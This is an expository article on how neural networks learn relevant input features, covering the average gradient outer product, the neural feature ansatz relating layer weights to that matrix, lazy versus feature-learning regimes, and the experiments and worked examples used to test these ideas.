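# How Neural Networks Identify Relevant Input Features: The Mathematical Accounts and Their Tests

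## What it means for a network to find relevant features

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of the pixels in a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as whether the person in the photograph wears glasses. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels on a set of examples, without anyone programming in a description of glasses. As it trains, the network comes to respond strongly to some patterns in the input and hardly at all to others, which researchers call feature learning. Since 2022, Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at UC San Diego, and his collaborators have argued that a single formula describes much of feature learning. Other theorists have derived the formula in special cases, found cases where it fails, and proposed replacements.

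### Layers, weights and two kinds of gradient

A network works in layers. The first layer receives the input $x$, a column of $d$ numbers. For a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, $d$ is 27,648, because each pixel has three colour values. The layer multiplies $x$ by its weight matrix $W$, which has one row for each neuron and one column for each input number. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer, which has its own weight matrix. The last layer produces the prediction $f(x)$. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives every number from the previous layer, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters across the image.

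Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. A common choice is half the sum of squared differences between labels and predictions, $L=\frac12\sum_i (y_i-f(x_i))^2$. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Practitioners often add to $L$ a penalty called weight decay, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum w^2$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient of $L$ keeps offsetting the shrinkage.

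The gradient in that update is taken with respect to the weights, but much of the theory of feature learning concerns the gradient of the output with respect to the *input*. For example, a single ReLU neuron, $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$, might have weights $w=(3,0)$ and input $x=(1,5)$. The weighted sum is 3, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. The gradient with respect to the weights is therefore the input, $(1,5)$, and the gradient with respect to the input is the weights, $(3,0)$. Gradient descent uses $(1,5)$ to update the weights, while $(3,0)$ describes how the output responds to changes in the input. Raising the first input number by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, but small changes to the second have no effect, even though it is larger.

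### What $W^\top W$ records

Suppose the input to a layer changes by a small vector $v$. The layer's weighted sums then change by $Wv$, and the squared length of that change is $\|Wv\|^2=v^\top W^\top W v$. The matrix $W^\top W$ therefore records how strongly the layer amplifies a change in any given direction. A small case:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

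Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one column of $W$, which is the total squared weight on one input number. Here both are 5, so the two inputs look equally important. The off-diagonal entry, 3, measures how their effects combine. If both inputs rise by 1, the weighted sums change by $(4,0)$, with squared length 16. If one rises and the other falls by 1, they change by $(0,2)$, with squared length 4. The layer therefore amplifies the sum of its inputs far more than their difference. The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are the eigenvectors of $W^\top W$, with eigenvalues 8 and 2. An eigenvalue of zero would mean that changing the inputs along that eigenvector had no effect on the weighted sums.

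Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, call $W^\top W$ the neural feature matrix, or NFM. One reason to study it instead of $W$ is that it does not depend on how the neurons are numbered, so swapping the two rows of $W$ above leaves it unchanged. Another is that its diagonal has one entry per input number, so if a first layer takes in images, one can draw the diagonal as an image to see which pixels have large weights.

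However, the matrix describes only one layer, and later layers may discard what that layer amplifies. If we omit the ReLU from the example and the next layer uses only the second neuron, then $f(x)=x_1-x_2$. The output depends only on the difference between the inputs, even though the first layer amplifies their sum most.

### Features, and three questions about them

A feature is a direction or pattern in the input, or in a layer's activations, that the model uses to make its prediction. In the glasses task, as UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?* explains, the relevant patterns are in the upper face, around the eyes and nose, and the network can ignore the hair and chin. The literature also uses the term more loosely. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also apply it to the whole vector of numbers that enters a layer, including any the model doesn't use, and they note that earlier work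 took "feature learning" to mean any change in a network's internal representations during training.

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running three questions together:

- Which directions does the model's output depend on? This concerns only the function $f$. Anyone who can compute input gradients can answer it without looking at a single weight, and the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix built from those gradients, is the usual tool.
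- How do the weights encode those directions? This concerns $W$. The neural feature ansatz (NFA) is the conjecture that in a trained network $W^\top W$ mirrors the AGOP.
- How does training find them? This concerns the path gradient descent takes from random weights to useful ones.

The small network that computes $x_1-x_2$ shows why the weights and the function need separate treatment. For hand-chosen weights, $W^\top W$ and the input gradients can point in entirely different directions. If they agree in trained networks, training must have caused this, and that needs an explanation.

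### Kernel machines and the cost of a fixed similarity

The natural foil for a network that learns features is a kernel machine, an older kind of model that predicts by comparison. It starts from a kernel $K(x,z)$, a formula for how similar two data points are. The Laplace kernel, for example, is $K(x,z)=\exp(-\gamma\|x-z\|)$, which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The prediction for a new point is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points,

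$$f(x)=\sum_i c_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

and training consists of solving one system of linear equations for the coefficients $c_i$. The labels enter through the coefficients. They have no influence on $K$, which stays as the designer chose it.

A small example shows the effect of this. Let each data point consist of 101 numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and let the label depend only on the first. Two points that agree on the first number still disagree on about 50 of the other hundred. Each disagreement adds 4 to the squared distance, so the points lie at a squared distance of about 200. Two points that also disagree on the first number lie at about 204. This difference of 4 is small compared with the chance variation from the hundred irrelevant numbers, which has a standard deviation of 20. The coefficients can compensate to some extent, and with enough examples the irrelevant disagreements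 average out, but the kernel still includes them in the distance whatever the coefficients are.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran a similar test with 30 input numbers, 1,000 training examples and a target equal to the product of the first two inputs. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) concentrated its first-layer weights on those two inputs and predicted new examples far better than the Laplace kernel did. They found the same on photographs of house numbers, where the task is to name the central digit despite the distracting digits beside it. Deep networks picked out the central digit and beat the Laplace kernel by about 10% in test accuracy.

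Fixed kernels can still outperform neural networks. In the same work, the Laplace kernel averaged 83.76% accuracy across 121 tabular classification tasks, compared with 79.37% for ordinary neural networks. The tables average only about 29 columns, and presumably someone chose most of these because they seemed relevant, so a model gains little from being able to learn which inputs to ignore.

### Lazy training and feature learning

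A neural network can itself turn into a kernel machine. If it is very wide, meaning that it has very many neurons per layer, each weight needs to move only a tiny amount for the network as a whole to fit the data. Over such small movements the output is close to a linear function of the weights:

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

where $w_0$ stands for the random starting weights. Gradient descent on this linear model gives the same answer as a kernel machine with $K(x,z)=\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot\nabla_w f(z;w_0)$, the neural tangent kernel or NTK. Two inputs count as similar under this kernel if the same small change to the weights moves both predictions the same way. The starting weights fix the kernel before training has used a single label.

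Theorists call this lazy training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the internal representations in this regime as essentially frozen, and contrasts it with the "rich" or feature-learning regime, in which the network's effective kernel evolves towards the function it must learn. In the doctoral thesis *Foundations of Machine Learning*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used the NTK successfully to fill in missing parts of images and for virtual drug screening, but judged that without feature learning it lacks something critical to the success of neural networks. Feature-learning networks also beat the NTK on the house-number photographs, by about 5%.

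*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) notes that the size of the starting weights matters as well as width: large weights also lead to lazy training, while small ones favour the rich regime. At any finite width, the distinction between the regimes is a matter of degree. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) measured this by computing the relative change in the kernel over training. In the lazy regime, the change is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so making a network four times as wide halves it. Doubling a factor that scales the network's output has the same effect.

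A kernel can change without becoming better suited to the task, so *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) distinguishes two definitions of feature learning. Under the weak definition, a network learns features if its kernel changes noticeably during training. The strict definition says that a network learns *useful* features only if the kernel's alignment with the task improves. Alignment is high when the kernel assigns high similarity to points with similar labels. The strict definition is closer to what "finding relevant features" should mean.

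*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) illustrates such a change with a small convolutional network that tells cats from automobiles. The book represents each test image by the 16 numbers the network computes just before its final layer, then plots the images on a two-dimensional map according to those numbers. With trained features, an image's nearest neighbour on the map belongs to the same class 78% of the time. With the random features of an untrained network, the figure is about 62%, and chance would give around 50%. So random features already carry some information about the class, which is part of why lazy networks work at all. Both percentages are rough because the map distorts distances.

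Whether feature learning improves predictions depends on the problem. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) reports from earlier experiments that the advantage varies heavily with task and architecture. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that on image tasks, convolutional networks generally do better with feature learning, while fully connected networks tend to do better with lazy training. One proposed reason is that lazy training yields smoother predictors, which helps if the target is also smooth.

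### The glasses experiment

The best-known illustration of feature learning in this line of work goes against that pattern, since it uses fully connected networks on images and the network that learns features performs better. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks, each with two hidden layers and ReLU activations, to detect glasses in photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labeled for attributes such as smiling or wearing a necktie. They trained all the weights in one network, but in the other they left the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers.

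Both networks fitted the training images equally well, but the fully trained network made significantly fewer errors on new images. In the frozen network, the diagonal of the first-layer matrix $W^\top W$ stayed as it was at the start. In the fully trained network, the diagonal, drawn as an image, developed during training into a recognisable pair of glasses, because the layer had come to put its heaviest weights on the pixels where frames and lenses sit.

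Because both networks perform equally well on the training images, the comparison rules out the explanation that the frozen network was simply too weak. A frozen random layer gives every pixel roughly the same total weight, so hair, background and chin reach the later layers at the same strength as the eyes. The later layers can still combine these inputs to match every training label, but the result is more likely to depend on accidental details of the particular photographs. It is less clear why a fully connected network benefits from training its first layer here, since such networks often do better with lazy training. A plausible explanation is that faces in CelebA sit in much the same position in every picture, so the first layer can select the eyes by selecting a fixed set of pixels. This would not work for images where the object can appear anywhere.

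The frozen network was not quite lazy, because its second layer was still trained and could learn features from the first layer's random mixtures. The network would be exactly a kernel machine only if every layer except the last were frozen. The experiment therefore isolates the benefit of training the first layer, which is narrower than the benefit of feature learning in general.

A second experiment in the same work tracks one network as it learns to tell aeroplanes from trucks. The colour of a small star in the corner of each image indicated the correct answer. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images before its first layer had learned any features, but its accuracy on new images was then roughly 80%. As training went on, the first layer put more and more weight on the star's pixels, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. The star has nothing to do with aircraft, but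 a feature counts as relevant in this literature if it helps to predict the labels, whether or not a person would consider it a good reason for the answer.

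## Measuring which inputs a trained model depends on

To find out whether a model uses an input, one can change that input slightly and see how far the prediction moves. The input gradient $\nabla f(x)$ collects the answers for all $d$ inputs, but only at a single data point, and a pixel that matters in one photograph may not matter in the next. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, combines the gradients at all $n$ data points into one $d\times d$ matrix:

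$$A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

Each term in the sum is a matrix whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the derivative of the output with respect to input $j$ times its derivative with respect to input $k$. $A$ is the average of these matrices over the data.

### From slopes to influence

The matrix gives the model's sensitivity in every direction, not only along the individual inputs. Let $z$ be a direction, written as a vector of length 1, and move a data point $x$ a small distance $\varepsilon$ along it. The output changes by about $\varepsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot z$. This may be positive at some data points and negative at others, so we square it before averaging to stop the two from cancelling. Since $\nabla f(x)\cdot z$ equals both $z^\top\nabla f(x)$ and $\nabla f(x)^\top z$, its square is $z^\top\nabla f(x)\nabla f(x)^\top z$. The direction $z$ is the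 same for every data point and so comes outside the average:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot z\big)^2=z^\top A\,z .$$

So $z^\top A z$, multiplied by $\varepsilon^2$, is the average squared change in the output when every data point moves by $\varepsilon$ along $z$.

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the most influential direction, as Tansley, Massart and Cartis point out in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). If $v_1,\dots,v_d$ are the eigenvectors of $A$ and $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$ the eigenvalues, then $z^\top A z=\sum_k\lambda_k(z\cdot v_k)^2$ for any unit vector $z$. The squares $(z\cdot v_k)^2$ add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and it is largest when all the weight is on $\lambda_1$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the mean squared slope along $v_k$, so if it is zero, the output is flat along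 $v_k$ at every data point.

### Two worked examples

Take a model with three inputs, $f(x)=3x_1+x_2$. Its gradient is $(3,1,0)$ everywhere, so averaging has no effect:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}9&3&0\\3&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has rank one, so the output depends on only one direction, $(3,1,0)$, which has eigenvalue $3^2+1^2=10$. Along $(1,-3,0)$, the effects of the first two inputs cancel and the output stays the same, even though each input affects the output on its own. The third input has no effect.

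The diagonal entries, 9 and 1, are the mean squared slopes in the single inputs. The off-diagonal entry, 3, is the mean product of the two slopes, which is needed when both inputs change. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rise by 1, the output changes by 4, and the matrix gives the square of that change as $9+1+2\cdot3=16$. If one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the last term becomes negative and the squared change is 4.

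Now let $f(x)=x_1x_2$, again with three inputs, and draw each input independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is $(x_2,x_1,0)$, so it differs from point to point, and

$$\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top=\begin{pmatrix}x_2^2&x_1x_2&0\\x_1x_2&x_1^2&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The averages of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ over the whole distribution are 1, and the average of $x_1x_2$ is 0, so the expected matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(1,1,0)$. Its two largest eigenvalues are equal, so every direction in the plane of the first two inputs has the same mean squared slope, and no single direction is the most influential.

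An off-diagonal entry measures whether the slopes in two inputs tend to have the same sign, not whether the inputs interact. The entry is 3 for $3x_1+x_2$, where the inputs simply add up, and 0 for $x_1x_2$, where the effect of each input depends entirely on the other. The matrix also doesn't determine the function, since $x_1x_2$ and $\frac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ both give $\mathrm{diag}(1,1,0)$.

For images, researchers often look only at the diagonal and draw it as a picture. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this for a network that detects lipstick in CelebA photographs with 90.79% accuracy, and found that the brightest pixels lay on the eyes. They checked this by editing the test photographs. When they gave everyone the same person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66%. When they replaced the eyes, using the diagonal to decide which pixels to swap, accuracy fell by 27.22%, to slightly above chance.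 The check is useful because gradients describe only tiny changes, and replacing someone's eyes is a large one.

### Several outputs and inner layers

A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, each with its own gradient. These gradients are the rows of the Jacobian $J(x)$. The AGOP becomes the average of $J(x)^\top J(x)$, which equals the sum of the separate outputs' AGOPs. As before, $z^\top J^\top J z=\|Jz\|^2$ is the squared length of the change in the whole output vector. *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct* (2020) introduced an estimator for this version because earlier statistical work had covered only regression and two-class problems.

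For a network with a single linear layer, $f(x)=Wx$, the Jacobian is $W$ at every data point, so the AGOP equals $W^\top W$. With more layers, the AGOP can differ from $W^\top W$ for the first layer. In the small network described earlier that computes $x_1-x_2$, the AGOP is $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$, whereas $W^\top W$ for the first layer is $\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix}$.

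One can also compute the matrix partway through a network. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the list of numbers that enters layer $\ell$, and let $f_\ell$ be the rest of the network, from layer $\ell$ to the output. The AGOP at layer $\ell$ is

$$A_\ell=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f_\ell\big(h_\ell(x_i)\big)\,\nabla f_\ell\big(h_\ell(x_i)\big)^\top,$$

with the gradient taken with respect to $h_\ell$ instead of $x$. In the small network, the second layer receives $h=(2x_1+2x_2,\;x_1-x_2)$ and returns its second entry. The gradient is $(0,1)$, so the AGOP there is $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$: the output ignores the first neuron. The size of $A_\ell$ depends on the width of the layer. In networks that Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained on faces, the matrix was $64\times64$ at the inner layers but $27{,}648\times27{,}648$ at the input, which is more than 760 million entries.

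### Multi-index functions and the central subspace

Both worked examples have an input that does nothing, which makes the zero row easy to spot. More often every input matters a little but the function depends only on a few combinations of them. A *multi-index function* has the form

$$f(x)=g(Ux),$$

where $U$ is a matrix with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, $r$ is much smaller than $d$, and $g$ is any function of $r$ numbers. With $r=1$ it is a single-index function, such as $(x_1+\dots+x_{100})^2$, which uses a hundred inputs but only one direction.

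The same $f$ can have many such descriptions, because $U$ can contain unnecessary rows. The *central subspace* is the span of the rows when $U$ has as few rows as possible. Bruna and Hsu, in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), define it more carefully as the intersection of all subspaces that suffice to determine $f$. They note that this intersection also suffices if, for example, the inputs fill an open convex region.

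The expected gradient outer product, or EGOP, is the same matrix as the AGOP, but for the true target function and averaged over the whole data distribution. Its connection to the central subspace takes only the chain rule. Differentiating $g(Ux)$ gives

$$\nabla f(x)=U^\top\nabla g(Ux),$$

so every gradient is a combination of the rows of $U$. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top\big]=U^\top\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla g(Ux)\,\nabla g(Ux)^\top\big]\,U .$$

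Multiplying any vector by this matrix ends with a multiplication by $U^\top$, so the result is a linear combination of the rows of $U$. The range of the EGOP, the set of all such results, therefore lies in the central subspace.

The range of the EGOP also contains the whole central subspace. Otherwise, some nonzero direction $w$ in the central subspace would be perpendicular to the gradient with probability one. Then $f$ would not change along $w$, and we could describe $f$ without it, which contradicts the assumption that $U$ had as few rows as possible. So the eigenvectors of the EGOP with nonzero eigenvalues span exactly the directions the target depends on.

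A trained model and a finite data set give the AGOP, which differs from the EGOP for two reasons. The first is sampling error, which in the $x_1x_2$ example with 100 data points would typically put the off-diagonal entry about 0.1 away from zero. The second is that the model may approximate the target poorly, and averaging more of its gradients doesn't fix this. This second error isn't a problem if the aim is to understand the model, because the lipstick network really does use the eyes. It is a concern if the aim is to find the central subspace, though Zhu, Davis and colleagues prove in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression* (2026) that a kernel machine's AGOP can find that subspace before the machine's predictions are accurate.

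### Where the idea came from

Statisticians and economists used average gradients long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In *Investigating Smooth Multiple Regression by the Method of Average Derivatives*, Härdle and Stoker (1987) showed how to find the weights, up to a common scale, when a response depends on a weighted sum of the inputs through an unknown nonlinear function. If $f(x)=g(u\cdot x)$, the average gradient is $\mathbb E[g'(u\cdot x)]\,u$, which points along $u$ whatever $g$ is. In *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients*, Powell, Stock and Stoker (1989) developed an easily computed version that weights each gradient by the density of the data at that point.

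This method fails if the slopes cancel. Bruna and Hsu note that for $g(t)=t^2$ and Gaussian inputs the average slope is zero, so the average gradient contains no information about $u$. The average gradient is also zero for $x_1x_2$, and because it is a single vector, it can't identify more than one direction. Averaging the outer product of the gradient with itself solves both problems. For $g(u\cdot x)$ this gives the matrix $\mathbb E[g'(u\cdot x)^2]\,uu^\top$, whose coefficient is zero only if the slope is zero almost everywhere.

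Samarov studied this matrix in 1993, and Xia and colleagues built an estimator on it in 2002, called *outer product of gradients*. The estimator fits a linear model around each data point, uses its slopes to estimate the gradient there, averages the outer products of these gradients and keeps the top eigenvectors (*Enhancements of nonparametric generalized likelihood ratio test*, 2015). The hard part is estimating the slopes from noisy data. In high dimensions most points have no close neighbours, and Bruna and Hsu warn that accurate estimates may need a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d$.

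A rough estimate of the EGOP may be enough in practice. In *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct*, Trivedi, Wang and colleagues (2014) fitted a simple kernel predictor, nudged each input up and down, and estimated the slopes from the differences in its predictions. They proved that, under mild conditions, this method converges to the EGOP as the amount of data grows. They then used the matrix to measure distances between data points, so that differences along influential directions counted for more, and compared this with rescaling each input by its own average slope. Both methods improved predictions on synthetic data with 50 inputs of very unequal importance. When the researchers rotated the inputs, so that the important directions no longer lined up with single inputs, rescaling worked much less well but the full matrix was barely affected, which suggests that the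 matrix's diagonal is a good summary only if the relevant features are individual inputs.

Engineers use the same matrix to study computer simulations. They call the span of its top eigenvectors the *active subspace*, a term that *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) traces to a 2010 doctoral thesis by Russi. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, give the example $\exp(0.7x_1+0.3x_2)$. This function varies only along the direction $(0.7,0.3)$, which can be found from a single gradient computed at any point. Ranking the inputs individually would put $x_1$ ahead of $x_2$ but would not show this. Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, list applications to jet engines, lithium-ion batteries and the spread of Ebola, with 5 to 100 inputs. They also note that the matrix's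 diagonal entries were already a standard measure of an input's importance.

The software that trains a neural network can also compute its input gradients, so someone studying the network, like the engineer and unlike the statistician, doesn't have to estimate slopes from noisy data. The AGOP therefore takes little compute and describes the model precisely, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned the right function.

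### What an average hides

Suppose the output has slope 1 in the first input everywhere, but slope 5 in the second input for 1% of the data points and 0 for the rest. The diagonal entries are 1 and $0.01\times25=0.25$. The second input looks a quarter as important as the first, although it has five times the effect in the cases where it matters. A random sample of 100 data points has a 37% chance of containing none of these cases, which would make the second entry exactly zero. Squaring can also distort the ranking in the other direction. If the slope were 20 in the same 1% of cases, the second entry would be 4 and the second input would rank first.

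Constantine and colleagues warn that sampled gradients can miss the true directions when a function varies only in a small part of its domain, with step functions as an extreme case. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 when $x_1$ passes zero, it depends entirely on $x_1$, but the slope is zero at every data point that isn't exactly on the jump, so the AGOP is zero too. A classifier that outputs probabilities can have a similar problem, because the probabilities barely change wherever the model is very confident.

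The diagonal entries also depend on the inputs' units. Measuring a length in metres instead of centimetres multiplies its slope by 100 and its diagonal entry by 10,000, so comparisons between inputs make sense only on a common scale. Because the slopes are squared, the matrix doesn't show whether raising an input raises or lowers the output.

A different problem arises when the relevant direction changes from point to point. Constantine and Diaz give the example $f(x)=\|x\|^2$, the squared distance from the origin. At any point other than the origin, only moving towards or away from the origin changes the output at first order. But this direction varies with $x$, so when the inputs are spread evenly over a cube centred on the origin, all the eigenvalues are equal. The average correctly indicates that every direction matters equally across the whole data set, but it hides the fact that only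 one direction matters at each point.

In *Local EGOP for Continuous Index Learning*, Kokot, Hemmady and colleagues (2026) deal with this by averaging gradients only near the point where they want a prediction. Their algorithm begins with a round neighbourhood, fits linear models inside it and averages the outer products of their slopes, giving nearby points more weight. It then uses the resulting matrix to redefine distance. The neighbourhood shrinks along directions in which the function varies and stretches along those in which it doesn't, so it takes in more data points with similar values. The algorithm repeats these steps and keeps the version with the lowest error on held-out points. The researchers prove that if the function varies only along a curved surface, the rate at which the error falls with more data depends on the dimension of the surface and not on the number of inputs.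 The drawback is that each point needs its own matrix, so no single matrix describes the whole model.

### Explaining single image classifications

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, tested whether the average can help explain individual predictions. The simplest method, gradient saliency, computes the gradient of the predicted class's score for one image and shades each pixel by the size of its gradient entry. These maps are often noisy. Katakam multiplied each entry by $\sqrt{A_{jj}/\max_k A_{kk}}$, a number between 0 and 1 that is largest for pixels with steep slopes across the training set. Katakam also tested the diagonal of $A$ alone, which gives the same map for every image, and Integrated Gradients, a popular method that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one.

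Most of the tests use grey images of 8 by 8 pixels in which four pixels form a T or an L, so the correct explanation is known. A convolutional network with 234 weights learns to tell the shapes apart. The last test uses rendered scenes of metal and rubber objects, which a much larger network, ResNet-18, classifies by which material dominates. The scores below measure overlap as the number of pixels that are both highlighted and correct, divided by the number that are either highlighted or correct.

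| Task | Random map | Gradient saliency | Integrated Gradients | Saliency weighted by AGOP | AGOP diagonal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape, added to background | 0.059 | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.235 |
| Fixed shape, multiplied with background | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.204 | 0.337 |
| Shape moves and rotates | 0.061 | 0.225 | 0.540 | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Metal or rubber scenes | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.129 | 0.149 |

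When the shape stays in one place, the average helps a great deal. In the second task, the gradient at the shape's pixels depends on the random background, so any one image gives a poor map, but the squared gradients still add up at the shape's location over the training set. When the shape moves, the diagonal spreads over the whole image and scores little better than a random map, and the weighting adds almost nothing to ordinary saliency. Even in the first task, the weighting improves coverage but doesn't help find the most important pixel. The brightest pixel falls on the shape in 64.2% of images with the weighting and 66.7% without it.

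In another task, the label depends on an exclusive-or of pixel values, and no method's overlap exceeds 0.01. Katakam attributes this to gradients cancelling on average. Cancellation cannot fully explain the result for the AGOP, because its diagonal averages squared gradients, which do not cancel. In fact, the brightest pixel of that diagonal lies on the shape in about half the images, compared with 5% for a random map.

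Katakam concludes that the main findings also hold for the rendered scenes, where both AGOP methods beat Integrated Gradients. The evidence is weak, because Integrated Gradients does worse than a random map and the weighted AGOP method only matches one. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, beats them all with a score of 0.179. The AGOP diagonal alone does somewhat better than random on overlap, but its brightest pixel was not on a relevant object in any of the 500 test images.

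## The claim that a layer's weights record this measure

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the neural feature ansatz, or NFA, in 2022. An ansatz is an assumed form for an answer, to be checked afterwards. The NFA links how strongly a layer amplifies each direction in its input, recorded in $W^\top W$, to how strongly that direction affects the network's output, recorded in the AGOP.

### The formula

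Take a fully connected network, and let $W_\ell$ be the weight matrix of layer $\ell$ and $A_\ell$ the AGOP at that layer's input. The ansatz is that after training, in every layer,

$$W_\ell^\top W_\ell\;\propto\;A_\ell^{\,\alpha}$$

for some power $\alpha>0$. Raising $A_\ell$ to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. The proportionality sign allows each layer its own constant, so only relative sizes matter.

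If the formula holds, the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues of $W_\ell^\top W_\ell$ are proportional to those of the AGOP raised to the power $\alpha$. If the mean squared slope along one eigenvector is 16 times that along another, the corresponding eigenvalues of $W_\ell^\top W_\ell$ must differ by a factor of 16 when $\alpha=1$ and by a factor of 4 when $\alpha=1/2$. In the hand-built network that computes $x_1-x_2$, the eigenvectors match but the eigenvalues do not fit the formula. Along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are 8 and 2, while those of the AGOP are 0 and 2. The layer most strongly amplifies a direction that has no effect on the output, so no positive power can make the matrices proportional.

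Some agreement between the two matrices is automatic. If $g$ is the function that turns the layer's weighted sums into the output, then $f_\ell(h)=g(W_\ell h)$, and the chain rule gives

$$A_\ell=W_\ell^\top K_\ell\,W_\ell,$$

where $K_\ell$ is the AGOP with respect to the weighted sums. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, start their analysis from this identity, which holds for any weights, trained or random. It puts $W_\ell$ on both sides of the ansatz. If the layer gives a direction no weight, for example, the output can't depend on that direction, whatever the later layers do.

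For the ansatz to hold, training must give $K_\ell$ a particular form. The ansatz holds with $\alpha=1$ if $K_\ell$ is proportional to the identity matrix, meaning that the later layers are equally sensitive to every combination of the weighted sums. For $\alpha=1/2$, $K_\ell$ must be proportional to $W_\ell W_\ell^\top$, at least on the combinations that the layer can produce. The later layers must then be most sensitive to whatever this layer amplifies most. In the hand-built network, by contrast, the next layer does not use the neuron with the larger weights.

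### From plain proportionality to a power

The formula in the 2022 preprint has no exponent, which amounts to $\alpha=1$. *Science* published a revised version in March 2024. According to Tansley and colleagues, that version proposes $\alpha=1/2$ and proves it for two-layer linear networks under idealised training.

A rough argument shows where the two values of $\alpha$ come from. Suppose a network doubles its first-layer weights along some direction and leaves the later layers unchanged. The slope along that direction doubles, so $W^\top W$ and the AGOP both grow fourfold there, which fits $\alpha=1$. If the second layer also doubles its response to that direction, the slope grows fourfold and the AGOP sixteenfold, but the first layer's $W^\top W$ still grows only fourfold, which fits $\alpha=1/2$. The preprint's proofs mostly concern networks whose later layers stay fixed, so they give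 plain proportionality, as expected. For linear networks with more than two layers, Tansley and colleagues derive even smaller powers.

Later papers state the ansatz in different ways. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) allows any power up to 1 and uses $1/2$ in its experiments. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, allow any positive power. Beaglehole and colleagues drop the power and require only that the correlation between the two matrices be close to 1. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) states only that the matrices are "highly correlated".

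Some of these versions are easier to refute than others. Exact proportionality means a correlation of exactly 1, as *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) points out, so one clear exception would refute it as a universal law. Tansley and colleagues have constructed one with a small ReLU network. In practice the correlation is typically high but below 1, and according to *Emergence in non-neural models* it varies with the starting weights, the architecture, the data and the training procedure. A claim of high correlation is consistent with all this, but it is hard to refute unless it specifies how high. *FACT* (2026), by Adserà, Mallinar and colleagues, still calls the ansatz "an educated guess" without a theoretical basis. Belkin, one of the paper's co-authors, was among the researchers who proposed the ansatz.

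### How researchers score the agreement

To compare two matrices, researchers treat each as a long list of entries. The cosine similarity of matrices $M$ and $N$ is

$$\cos(M,N)=\frac{\sum_{j,k}M_{jk}N_{jk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{j,k}M_{jk}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j,k}N_{jk}^2}} .$$

It equals 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. It can't be negative here, because neither $W^\top W$ nor the AGOP has negative eigenvalues. Beaglehole and colleagues use this measure, as do Tansley and colleagues. Boix-Adsera and colleagues use Pearson correlation instead, which subtracts each matrix's average entry before applying the same formula. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also report correlations, and specify Pearson correlation when they compare single eigenvectors.

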